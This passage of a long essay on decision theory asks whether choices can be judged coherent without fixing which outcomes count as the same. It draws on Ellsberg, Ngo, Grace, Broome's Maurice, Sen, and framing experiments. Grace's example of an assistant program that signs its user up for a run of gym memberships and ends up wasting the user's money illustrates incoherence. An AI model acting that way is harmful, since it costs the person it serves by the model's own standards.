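Something similar happens when an observer adds possibilities that the agent might have in mind. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) discusses a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Bet A pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, bet B if it is green, bet C if it is red or blue, and bet D if it is green or blue. It seems natural to choose A over B and D over C. But the first choice implies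 that red is more likely than green, and the second implies the reverse, so no probabilities for the three colors fit both.

Schipper supposes that the person slightly doubts what the experimenter said and thinks there might be one extra ball on which A and D pay and B and C do not. With 30 balls of each color and one of the extra kind, bets A through D are worth about $34, $33, $66 and $67, so both choices maximize expected value. You can't tell from the choices alone which list of possibilities the person had in mind. Schipper concludes that what behavior implies always depends on the starting points the analyst assumes.

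We might hope to avoid the problem by measuring coherence in degrees. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* compares how likely we are to get a policy by picking an optimal policy for a random reward function with how likely we are to get it by picking a policy at random. The paper finds that in small deterministic environments, features such as how often a policy stays in the same state help predict how coherent it is by this measure, and that coherent policies tend to keep their options open.

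Their measure still depends on how we divide the states. Suppose the states record the full history, so they form a tree. Suppose also that all states at the same step have the same number of successors, and that we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be optimal, because swapping any two branches leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged. The measure therefore gives the circular trader and the careful shopper the same score.

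### Whether the merging already contains the conclusion

A reader commenting on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah's essay about the twitching robot, objected that Yudkowsky plainly had states of the world in mind rather than histories, and that we should expect an AI's utility function to be about such states. Shah replied that this expectation is an intuition and doesn't follow from the theorem. He also doubted that using states of the world would make the argument work, unless the states were very coarse and included only the features humans care about.

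The lemma helps explain his doubt. A detailed snapshot of the world contains traces of how it came about, such as receipts, footprints and memories, so judging an agent by snapshots lets us count almost as much behavior as coherent as judging it by full histories does. We can remove the traces by recording only what people care about, but then we need a separate reason to think an AI system would care about the same things.

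A reader of the toy theorem made a similar complaint about resources. The reader agreed that maximizers of utility functions over the resources people think in terms of look dangerous, but saw no argument that a superintelligent system would be one of them. Wentworth answered that people will train AI systems to use such resources efficiently, because people care about them and can easily measure them. This is a reason to expect efficiency from the systems people build, but it rests on facts about the builders rather than on a theorem.

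Wentworth added that he now prefers a different argument, that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as if it were maximizing a utility function over things far away in space or time, whatever those things are. The reader replied that this still assumes a restricted set of resources, since otherwise we could redescribe any short-sighted maximizer as a long-term one. Wentworth disagreed, saying his theorem needs a notion of space and time but not of resources. The reader then argued more generally that, for any system, we can look at its distant effects and invent a labelling under which exactly those effects score highest.

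If the final states are just the three foods, Wentworth is right, because no way of scoring the foods makes the cookie agent coherent. But if the final state also records the path, the reader is right, because every policy is coherent under some scoring. So distance in time isn't enough to judge coherence, and we also need to know that different paths lead to the same final state.

Another participant raised this as a gap in the theorem, noting that for someone with complete knowledge of the present and unlimited computing power, a preference never to lie amounts to an absurdly complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules on January 1, 2050. The participant considered this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many paths lead to the same endpoint. For example, a person who cares about what a ledger will contain in 2050 can do whatever they like for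 25 years and then hack into it. Wentworth accepted the technical point but added that real agents never observe the complete state, so a proper treatment would need to include uncertainty. On this view, whether two paths count as reaching the same state depends on what the agent can measure, which differs between agents.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had raised the same difficulty in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The standard axioms concern preferences at a single moment, but the argument about advanced AI concerns behavior over time, so he asks what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, no set of choices is incoherent. If they are snapshots of the world, each with a fixed value, then someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco seems incoherent, assuming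 they could have stayed put.

But the traveller never returns to quite the same state. They are older and have new memories, and the sun has moved. If we treat this as a different state, the traveller no longer counts as incoherent when we judge by snapshots, just as when we judged by histories. We could leave memories out of the state, but Ngo points out that a few bits of information from exploring can be extremely valuable. Without memories in the state, a person would count as incoherent for leaving a good restaurant to find out whether another is better and then coming back.

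Snapshots also leave out goals like the climber's wish to reach the summit on foot. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. You can't tell from a single snapshot whether the author has succeeded, since records can disappear or be forged. One could object that because the laws of physics are reversible, a snapshot in full physical detail does contain the whole past. Ngo replies that such snapshots would have all the problems of histories.

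He concludes that the claim about advanced agents has content only if we sort outcomes by features that humans consider important and that don't extend over time, and that the standard coherence arguments no longer apply once we do so. He suggests talking instead about whether an agent seems goal-directed, which is openly a matter of judgment. In a note he later added at the top, he wrote that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful but still stood by the broad thrust.

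The point about the traveller's return is hard to rebut from behavior alone. It is weaker if the traveller sees no difference that matters between San Francisco before and after the trip, and regrets the $150.

### Preferences inside the agent

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, so an agent is not coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. A creature that twitches on the ground might be doing exactly what it wants. But if its real preferences don't favor that sequence of twitches, and it can notice the conflict and correct itself, its behavior will change.

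Her more realistic example is an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and still can't attend morning classes. An observer could suppose that the program wanted this exact sequence, or that it likes prices with a large sum of prime factors. But if the program wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has wasted the user's money by its own standards.

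Grace also compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy just to sit together. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off once its couple settles the argument.

If an agent's internal preferences settle whether it is coherent, the states to keep apart are the ones the agent itself distinguishes. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. She doesn't consider it incoherent and sees no internal pressure on it to change. Its owner might still want to change it, because if the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the creature then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better. The creature is coherent under its own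 description, which includes the day of the week, but the pair is wasteful under the owner's description.

Ngo answered that Grace had not described the internal features well enough to use them. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favoring some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. This defines preferences by behavior, so the original objection still applies. We would also have to decide which outcomes and circumstances count as the same.

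Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die from too much damage, but nobody can say what a real person's health points are. A reader replied that such theorems would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that such a system could help set priorities, but thought it would mislead someone designing an artificial liver, who needs to understand cells and tissues.

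Shah replied to Grace that her argument works if we start by assuming that an agent cares about things, and that these things are probably simple. But that already assumes the agent is goal-directed. The two largely agreed that her argument is about how a system with weak goals might come to have stronger ones.

Suppose we open a program that plays Wentworth's number game and find a table with one entry for each number at each turn. We then don't have to infer the program's preferences from its behavior. The table has a single entry for 25 at turn 6, however the program got there, so we can see which histories it merges. We can also test the Bellman equation directly on the entries.

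This test can find a program incoherent even where every policy would pass a test of behavior alone. Suppose the states form a tree, and the program stores a value of 5 for a state whose only two successors have values of 3 and 4. The program moves to the state worth 4. Some other table of values would explain that choice, but the program's own values contradict one another, so it looks coherent without being coherent, which is exactly the distinction Grace draws.

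A contradiction in the table need not lead to a bad choice. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* goes too far in claiming that a system whose values break the equation maximizes no utility function over final states. If we add 10 to every value at turn 5, the equation fails there, but the program still ranks its options the same way and plays exactly as well. Keeping the error would not hurt its play, so it would have none of the incentive to reform that Grace describes.

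Few agents store their values under labels that we can read. In Q-learning, which Wentworth also mentions, training produces a neural network that estimates how valuable each action is. We could change the network's input to see which differences affect its estimate. But almost any change will shift the estimate a little, so we would have to choose how small a shift to ignore.

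## A traveller whose circular preferences have a reason

Unlike a network that estimates the value of actions, a person can tell us which differences matter to them and why. The philosopher John Broome gives an example that depends on such an explanation in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and returns to it in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice chooses between two of three options at a time: staying at home, visiting Rome and going mountaineering. He prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. If the outcomes are the three destinations, no utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(home) > u(Rome) > u(mountaineering) > u(home).

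Maurice has a reason for each choice. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome because cities bore him, and he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly and he doesn't want to be a coward. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because a trip to Rome is cultured. These reasons make it hard to call him irrational, although his preferences are circular, like the pizza agent's.

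To produce a cycle like this, a person only has to care about two or more features of the options, such as boredom and cowardice, that matter in some pairings but not others (Filipović 2024, *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*).

### Splitting home in two

The usual defense of Maurice is that "home" covers two outcomes, staying home with cowardice and staying home without it. Suppose that home without cowardice has a utility of 4, Rome 3, mountaineering 2 and home with cowardice 1. Maurice stays home when the alternative is Rome, because home is worth 4, but goes mountaineering when that is the alternative, because home is then worth only 1. These preferences are not circular, so Maurice is coherent relative to an ontology that includes both destinations and cowardice.

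The same defense works for people who seem to deserve it less. Filipović's Herb invests in shares, and his only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. If we split "Fiat" into Fiat-instead-of-Renault and Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen, and put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom, his preferences become as transitive as Maurice's.

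We can describe any agent as coherent by labelling each option with the menu it came from. We then give utility 1 to each labelled option the agent takes and 0 to each one it leaves. No labelled option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. This description is much coarser than a complete history, since it records only one menu and one choice. By the refinement lemma, an agent that is coherent on this description is also coherent on every finer one. So removing most of the detail from histories doesn't solve the problem if the menu stays in.

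The cowardice explanation has the advantage over labels that we can test it on a new menu. If Maurice can choose among all three options at once, staying at home is cowardly, so his utilities are 3 for Rome, 2 for mountaineering and 1 for home, and he should go to Rome. If he stays at home, these numbers are wrong. Labels for pairs of options don't yield a prediction here, because a menu of three needs new labels, and we can choose those to fit whatever he does.

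A money pump may not separate good splits from bad ones, because Maurice can lose money to one even though his four-outcome ranking is transitive. Suppose he has a place on the mountaineering trip and $100. A trader offers him Rome for $1, then home for $1, then the mountains again for $1. He accepts each time and ends up with his original trip and $97. Broome thinks the trader cheated. Maurice paid for home without cowardice, and the trader turned this into home with cowardice by reopening the mountain trip. Broome compares this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, which is no evidence that the man is irrational.

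Filipović objects that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. If transitivity is justified because it protects people from exploitation, it ought to protect them from this pump. He concludes that money pumps work only on outcomes that people can exchange, such as trips and shares, and therefore can't justify transitivity for finer outcomes. But this pump works only if Maurice forgets his earlier choices. He gave up the mountains to go to Rome and then gave up Rome to go home, so he might already feel like a coward before the last offer. If he expected to feel that way, he would refuse to give up Rome and would be only $1 poorer. He would also keep Rome if he saw the last offer coming.

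### Differences that make a preference rational

Broome counts two outcomes as distinct if and only if some difference between them could rationally justify a preference. He calls such a difference a justifier. We could instead let people distinguish outcomes however they like and add rational requirements of indifference, which require a person to be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates.

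Both approaches lead to the same result. Suppose no justifier separates Herb's two ways of buying Fiat. If we count them as one outcome, his original cycle returns. If we count them as two, he must be indifferent between them. But he ranks Fiat-instead-of-Renault above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen, so he prefers one way of buying Fiat to the other, which the requirement forbids. Gustafsson's rule for his money pumps similarly treats outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them.

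For Broome, a fact about an outcome can be a justifier if it changes how good the outcome is. If turning down the mountains to stay at home really is cowardly, it is worse than merely staying at home, and Maurice is justified in distinguishing the two. If it is only prudent, perhaps because of an avalanche warning, he is not. Two people who make the same choices and give the same explanation can therefore get different verdicts. On this view, the variables come from facts about what is good, if there are such facts, rather than from the observer or the agent.

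It can be hard to say what these facts are. Filipović imagines that Maurice has a different reason to prefer mountaineering to staying at home. At home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down the real thing. To decide whether he may treat an evening at home with this feeling as a different outcome from one without it, we need to know whether feeling silly makes the evening worse. But Filipović argues that to know this, we first have to decide whether Maurice can rationally distinguish the two evenings. If silliness justifies the distinction, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen should not do the same, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative. Filipović suspects that Broome would reject silliness but isn't sure, and he takes this uncertainty as support for his objection.

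### Why a Humean cannot accept the rule

Broome uses Maurice against a view he calls Humean, after the philosopher David Hume. A Humean believes that no preference is irrational by itself, even a preference for the destruction of the world over the scratching of one's little finger. An extreme Humean stops there. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Filipović describes standard decision theory as a formal version of the moderate view, because its axioms restrict how preferences fit together and leave people free to want anything. Broome argues that the moderate view is unstable:

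1. If people may split outcomes however they like, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.
2. To rule out any pattern, we must sometimes require a person to be indifferent between two outcomes that they distinguish.
3. Such a requirement condemns a single preference, whatever else the person prefers. No Humean can accept this.

A moderate Humean must therefore become an extreme one or give up being a Humean.

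The moderate could reply that transitivity still restricts Maurice's preferences after we split his outcomes. He now has four outcomes, which makes six comparisons. Three are the choices we started with, and given those, transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering, Rome to home with cowardice, and home without cowardice to home with it. If he doesn't, his preferences are inconsistent even on the finer description.

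But he can't act on most of these preferences. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and home without cowardice, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home is cowardly. He can't choose between the two kinds of home either, since mountaineering is either on offer or not. A menu of all three destinations lets him compare Rome with cowardly home, which is how we tested him earlier. He might also pay a friend not to invite him climbing, which would reveal that he would rather not face the choice, but avoiding the invitation might be cowardly too.

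Broome calls the preferences that people can act on "practical preferences". If we label every option with its menu, we can always use the utilities of 1 and 0 from before to fill in the other comparisons and make the whole ranking transitive. The moderate Humean can therefore find fault with a person's preferences only where no choice will reveal them. Broome concludes that for a Humean, rationality places no limits on practical preferences. If so, an observer who sees only choices has no rational constraint to check them against.

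### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen reached a related conclusion without using a cycle. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes an apple when the fruit basket holds two, but takes nothing when it holds one, because it would be rude to take the last one. If the outcomes are "apple" and "nothing", she prefers nothing to an apple and an apple to nothing. She also breaks a standard condition on consistent choice, that someone who takes an option from a larger menu should also take it from any smaller menu that still contains it. But her behavior makes sense to anyone who knows table manners. Politeness is a reason to split "apple" into "the last apple" and "an apple that leaves one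 for someone else", just as cowardice was a reason to split "home".

A guest who takes the apple when there is only one and takes nothing when there are two breaks the same condition. We could excuse her by the same kind of split, and we hesitate only because we know of no custom or motive that fits. The two guests are equally inconsistent under that condition, and we judge them differently because of what we know about manners.

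A menu can also matter because of what it reveals. In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. If the acquaintance offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you stay at home. As in the apple case, adding an option changes your choice, but here we can explain the change without splitting any outcome by menu. Suppose that tea in an ordinary house is worth 10 to you, staying at home 5, and tea in a house where people use cocaine 0. If you think there is a 10% chance that people use cocaine in your acquaintance's house, accepting the invitation has an expected utility of 9. Once you hear about the cocaine, accepting has an expected utility of 0, because your beliefs have changed while your utilities have stayed the same. The dinner guest, by contrast, learns nothing about the apple from seeing that it is the last one.

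Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how to include manners in the theory of choice. They describe a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that one must not take from it. A person's choices are then rational relative to the norm if some preference relation makes the chosen options exactly the best of those that the norm permits. The guest prefers apples, and the norm removes the last apple from consideration. The method also works for Maurice. If he ranks home above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, and a norm forbids staying at home when the mountains are on offer, we can explain his three choices and predict that he will choose Rome when all three options are available.

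If any list can be a norm, however, the method can fit any choices. A norm could forbid every option that the agent didn't take. The only options left would be the ones it took, so its choices would fit an agent that is indifferent between everything. Bossert and Suzumura don't restrict where norms come from, though they stress that they don't endorse every norm their method can express. To learn anything about the agent from this method, we need to know the norm before we look at the choices, which is Sen's point again.

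### Letting the agent's concerns decide

Other philosophers would use the agent's own concerns to determine which differences count, so that nobody has to judge what it is rational to want. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses two such proposals, by Philip Pettit (1991) and James Dreier (1996).

Pettit argues that people want options because of their properties. John wants to go to the cinema tonight because he would see a film, and wants not to go because he would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him. On this view, two outcomes differ if they differ in a property that moves the agent. Maurice's two ways of staying home differ because he cares about cowardice, whether or not he ought to. Pettit accepts that decision theory then depends on everyday psychology for an account of what people care about.

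This gives coherence some content if the list of properties is short. A man who cares about cowardice should care about it on other occasions too. If Maurice cheerfully stays at home when his friends invite him to go caving, which frightens him just as much, we have reason to doubt his explanation. The more choices one property has to explain, the fewer patterns of choice fit, and we can apply this test without deciding whether cowardice is worth avoiding. But Maurice might say that he cares only about cowardice concerning mountains, and "being Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative" is a property too. If an agent may care about any property, we are back to labelling by menu. To shorten the list, we have to rely on our sense of what people intelligibly want, or on a ranking of the properties themselves, such as David Lewis's ranking by naturalness.

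Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about how the choice relates to the alternative he turns down. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational after all. If he does care, he should be able to imagine staying at home without cowardice and say whether he would like that better than mountaineering. Dreier thus relies on the preferences that no choice can reveal, and argues that people can know them fairly reliably through imagination. Leonard Savage's classic version of expected utility theory is a precedent, because it includes preferences over acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens, even though people can rarely choose such acts.

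Mamou tests the proposal on a woman he calls Mauricette, whose choices match Maurice's. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed home. Nothing here suggests that she would prefer home to the mountains in the choice we asked Maurice to imagine, so she seems to fail the test, although her reasons are as good as his. Dreier could answer that we have asked about the wrong outcome. For Mauricette, the outcome that changes with the alternative is Rome, so we should ask whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to home. Mamou anticipates this answer and objects that agents would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational.

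Herb is a harder case. Filipović argues that he passes Dreier's test, because he could sincerely prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen. He dislikes buying a Fiat when he could have had a Volkswagen. We can attribute suitable imagined preferences to any agent with circular practical preferences, so Dreier's rule doesn't exclude any pattern of choices.

But Herb's own aims give more grounds for criticizing him than Filipović allows. A Fiat share pays the same whether Herb turned down Renault or Volkswagen to buy it. If he cares only about his return, he has no reason to distinguish the two ways of buying Fiat, and he is incoherent by his own standards. If he also cares about which company he turned down, he has a second objective, and a Humean has no reason to object to it. In another version Filipović offers, Herb prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he expects Italian shares to do worse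 than German ones, given Italy's subordination to Germany in World War II. If all three choices rested on such beliefs about returns, he would have to expect less from Fiat than from Volkswagen, less from Volkswagen than from Renault, and less from Renault than from Fiat. We can criticize these beliefs without saying what he should want, and Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable when it comes with a false judgment.

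An agent's concerns can therefore make coherence a substantive requirement, but only if we know them independently of the choices we are judging. We can call Herb incoherent because we know he wants only a higher return. If we saw only his purchases, we could suppose he cares about whatever would make them consistent.

Mamou proposes that a description of a decision must include everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't defend both the description with three outcomes and the one with four, since at most one of them includes exactly what matters to him. Decision theorists can judge him once they have the right description, but finding it requires a separate theory. This stops people from switching descriptions when it suits them. Filipović replies that the agent's interests now determine both which outcomes are different and how to rank them. If an option appears at two places in someone's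 ranking, the person usually has a reason for this, and the same reason makes it count as two options, so few cycles would remain.

Letting the agent average over the finer outcomes doesn't avoid the problem either. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of "home" is the average value of its two kinds, weighted by their probabilities. If Maurice thinks they are equally likely, home is worth 2.5, so he would prefer Rome (3) to home and home to mountaineering (2). This removes the cycle but reverses two of his three choices. Maurice knows which alternative he is turning down, and Mamou sees nothing in rationality that requires Maurice to ignore it.

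Filipović would rather keep the outcomes coarse and stop demanding transitivity everywhere. Home is then the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 can still be different outcomes, because their difference doesn't depend on what else was on offer. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) also argues that transitivity is a constraint only in some cases. On this approach, Maurice is incoherent relative to destinations, but this is no longer a criticism. If he finds all three options acceptable and takes the first acceptable one he meets, no trader can lead him around the circle. Filipović suggests judging methods of choosing like this one by how well they perform in the agent's circumstances. We can measure Herb's performance in money, and he gains none from his cycle. For Maurice, we would first have to decide whether avoiding cowardice counts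 as success.

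## One disease problem in two wordings

Maurice's choices depended on which other options he had. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, kept the options the same and changed only the wording. They gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. Each student imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programs. One group of 152 read descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read descriptions in terms of deaths.

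| | Wording in lives saved | Wording in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sure program | A: 200 people will be saved (72% chose it) | C: 400 people will die (22%) |
| Risky program | B: 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are (28%) | D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

A and C appear to be the same program, as do B and D. The wording is a frame, a feature of the presentation that is assumed not to change the options.

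No student answered both questions, so we have to infer the contradiction by comparing the two groups' answers. If the groups were alike, at most 22% of people would choose the sure program under both wordings, so at least 72 − 22 = 50% would choose it when they read about lives saved and reject it when they read about deaths.

The effect has been replicated, though at a smaller size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014), with 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. They found a Cohen's d (the difference between two groups in standard deviations) of 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original. If choices overall divided about evenly, 0.60 corresponds to a gap of roughly 29 percentage points, rather than the original's 50. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the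 samples, and its size varied between samples no more than chance would explain.

Both programs lead to 400 deaths on average, so someone who cares only about the average is indifferent and might let the wording break the tie. Ties can't explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and one between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. No utility function that increases with total money fits the choices of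 the 73% who took the worse pair.

### Which descriptions count as the same

These choices seem to break description invariance, according to *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* one of the least controversial principles of rational choice. To state it exactly, let X be the set of descriptions that someone might read. Write x ~ y if x and y describe the same option, and x ≽ y if the person finds x at least as good as y. The relation ~ sorts the descriptions into classes, one for each option. Preferences satisfy description invariance if, whenever x ~ x′ and y ~ y′,

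x ≽ y if and only if x′ ≽ y′

The person is therefore indifferent between any two descriptions in the same class, so a utility function over descriptions must be constant on each class. Mapping each description to its class is a coarse-graining, and invariance requires that preferences not depend on the details it removes.

Now suppose that one person prefers A to B and D to C, as the two majorities did. Whether this violates invariance depends on ~:

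- If A ~ C and B ~ D, the preference for A over B implies a preference for C over D, and the person violates invariance.
- If no two descriptions are equivalent, the utilities u(A) = u(D) = 1 and u(B) = u(C) = 0 fit both choices.
- If B ~ D but A and C differ, u(A) = 2, u(B) = u(D) = 1 and u(C) = 0 fit both choices.

A critic therefore needs to deny only one of the two equivalences. As with merging states, making the equivalence relation finer can make an incoherent pattern of choices coherent, but it can never make a coherent pattern incoherent.

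We can't tell from the choices which relation to use, so anyone who puts such questions to students or language models has to supply it. Tversky and Kahneman did so by observing that the two problems are "effectively identical". They compared a frame to a viewpoint, since the taller of two mountains should not start to look shorter when we move. The comparison works if something corresponds to the mountain's height, and here the death toll seems to.

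Their own explanation of the results, prospect theory, uses different variables. People value gains and losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. A single value function can then explain both answers. Suppose, for illustration, that saving n lives has a value of √n and losing n lives has a value of −√n. Saving 200 is worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the person takes the sure program. Losing 400 is worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the person takes the gamble.

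The same result, 200 people alive and 400 dead, counts as a gain under one wording and a loss under the other. So when we judge whether this person is coherent relative to gains and losses, those are a function of the history only if the history includes the words the person read. An observer who leaves the words out has already decided that they shouldn't matter to the person's choice.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

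The psychologist David Mandel denies that most readers take A and C to be the same program. The usual argument that they are the same is that if exactly 200 of exactly 600 people survive, exactly 400 die. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015), Mandel calls this "proof by arithmetic". The argument assumes that readers take the numbers as exact, but in ordinary speech a number often sets a minimum. For example, someone who says you need $20 to get into a club doesn't mean that $30 will keep you out.

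If A saves at least 200 people and at least 400 die under C, A is the better program. Suppose a reader thinks every number the wording allows is equally likely. Then A saves 400 people on average, C saves 100, and the gamble saves 200 in both wordings. Choosing A over B and D over C saves the most lives on average each time, and the utilities follow the third pattern above.

Mandel tested this in 2014 with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. After people chose, he asked what the number in the sure option meant, and 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The usual effect appeared only among those who read the number as a minimum. Those who read it as exact showed no effect, and the few who read it as a maximum showed the reverse. But because he asked after they chose, some people may have picked a reading that justified their choice.

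He also changed the text to see if the readings would change. When the sure option accounted for all 600 people, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the share reading the numbers as exact rose to 59%, and the wording no longer affected choices. In another version, he explained that only 200 vaccines would be available. Then 71% read "200" saved as a maximum, and 64% read "400" dead as a minimum. With 600 people, at most 200 survivors means at least 400 deaths, so these readings make A and C equivalent again. Jou and colleagues had already found in 1996 that the wording did not affect choices when they gave this explanation.

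The simplest test is to add the word "exactly". In Mandel's closest copy of the original experiment, 58% chose the sure program when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount, and he had only about 38 people in each condition. In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people in each condition and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn used "exactly" with his classes over two years, and 63% of his students chose to save 200 for sure, while 25% chose to let 400 die for sure. Mandel published a reply on his website.

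Complete descriptions are a harder test of Mandel's view. If at least 200 out of 600 people survive and at least 400 don't, both numbers must be exact, so a reader who takes every number as a minimum still understands both wordings to describe the same program. Most earlier experiments with complete descriptions found no framing effect, as DeKay (2026) notes in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. He and Dou did find one in 2024, but that comparison included only 97 people. He therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, planning for 480 of them to see complete descriptions. Participants chose between programs for a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and the framing effect persisted.

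Missing information still seems to explain a good part of the original result. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that the standard problem describes the outcome of the sure option only partly, but describes the outcomes of the risky option in full. Experimenters have reversed the effect by changing which part they state, so that the sure program reads "400 people will not be saved" in one wording and "200 people will not die" in the other. Mandel is right that an experimenter can't establish A ~ C by subtraction alone. But some of the effect remains even when the wording makes it hard to read the two descriptions as different programs.

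### What a speaker's wording reveals

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raised another doubt in 2006, which applies even if everyone reads the numbers as exact. Two descriptions can be true in all the same situations and still tell a listener different things, because the speaker's choice of wording is also information.

People rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two explanations. The first is that "lean" has more pleasant associations, which would make the effect a bias. The second, from Sher and McKenzie, is that "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty. On this second explanation, a shopper who doesn't know the usual figure learns from the label how this beef compares with other beef. As in Sen's example of the host who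 offers tea or cocaine, the shopper's beliefs change but their utilities don't.

On this view, two descriptions are equivalent only if a listener would learn the same things from both. This is a stricter test than whether they are true in the same situations, so more behavior counts as coherent. Some independent experiments support the view. Speakers chose between descriptions according to what they took as the normal level, and listeners inferred that level from the description. Later experiments found that these inferences alone can produce framing effects like the one with beef, and that the effects were weaker when listeners had less to infer.

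It is less clear that this explains the disease problem, because the text already gives the normal level by saying that 600 people are expected to die without a program. Readers might still take "200 people will be saved" as a hint that the speaker recommends the program. DeKay's complete descriptions don't rule this out, because someone still had to choose whether to write "saved" and "not saved" or "do not die" and "die". We could test this by telling people that a coin toss had picked the wording. The two choices about money are harder to explain this way, because no hint from the experimenter would make a $240 win better than a $250 win.

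*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* separates errors, which violate a norm in a laboratory, from mistakes, which have consequences under natural conditions. A shopper who treats labels as hints makes an error when an experimenter has assigned the labels at random. The same habit may help the shopper in a store, where the butcher chose the label for a reason. So whether two labels are equivalent depends partly on whether the choice of label in that setting is correlated with anything the shopper cares about.

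If we treat every difference in choice as proof that the wordings meant different things, nobody could violate description invariance, and this reasoning becomes empty. We need evidence about meaning that doesn't come from the choices, such as Mandel's question about the numbers or the experiments on how speakers pick descriptions. We can also show people both wordings and ask whether they see a difference. People typically back down when someone points out a framing effect, and seeing both wordings together tends to weaken it. Those who back down were incoherent relative to an equivalence they accept themselves. For the rest, it is unclear which answer to respect. A government faces the same problem when it sets a default for pension savings.

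### Agamemnon's two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends people who value an outcome differently under two descriptions even though they know both fit it. He does so in his book *Frame It Again* (2020) and in a 2022 exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*.

In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy when the wind drops. A prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis will release the ships only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez attributes two preferences to him:

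1. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
2. He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

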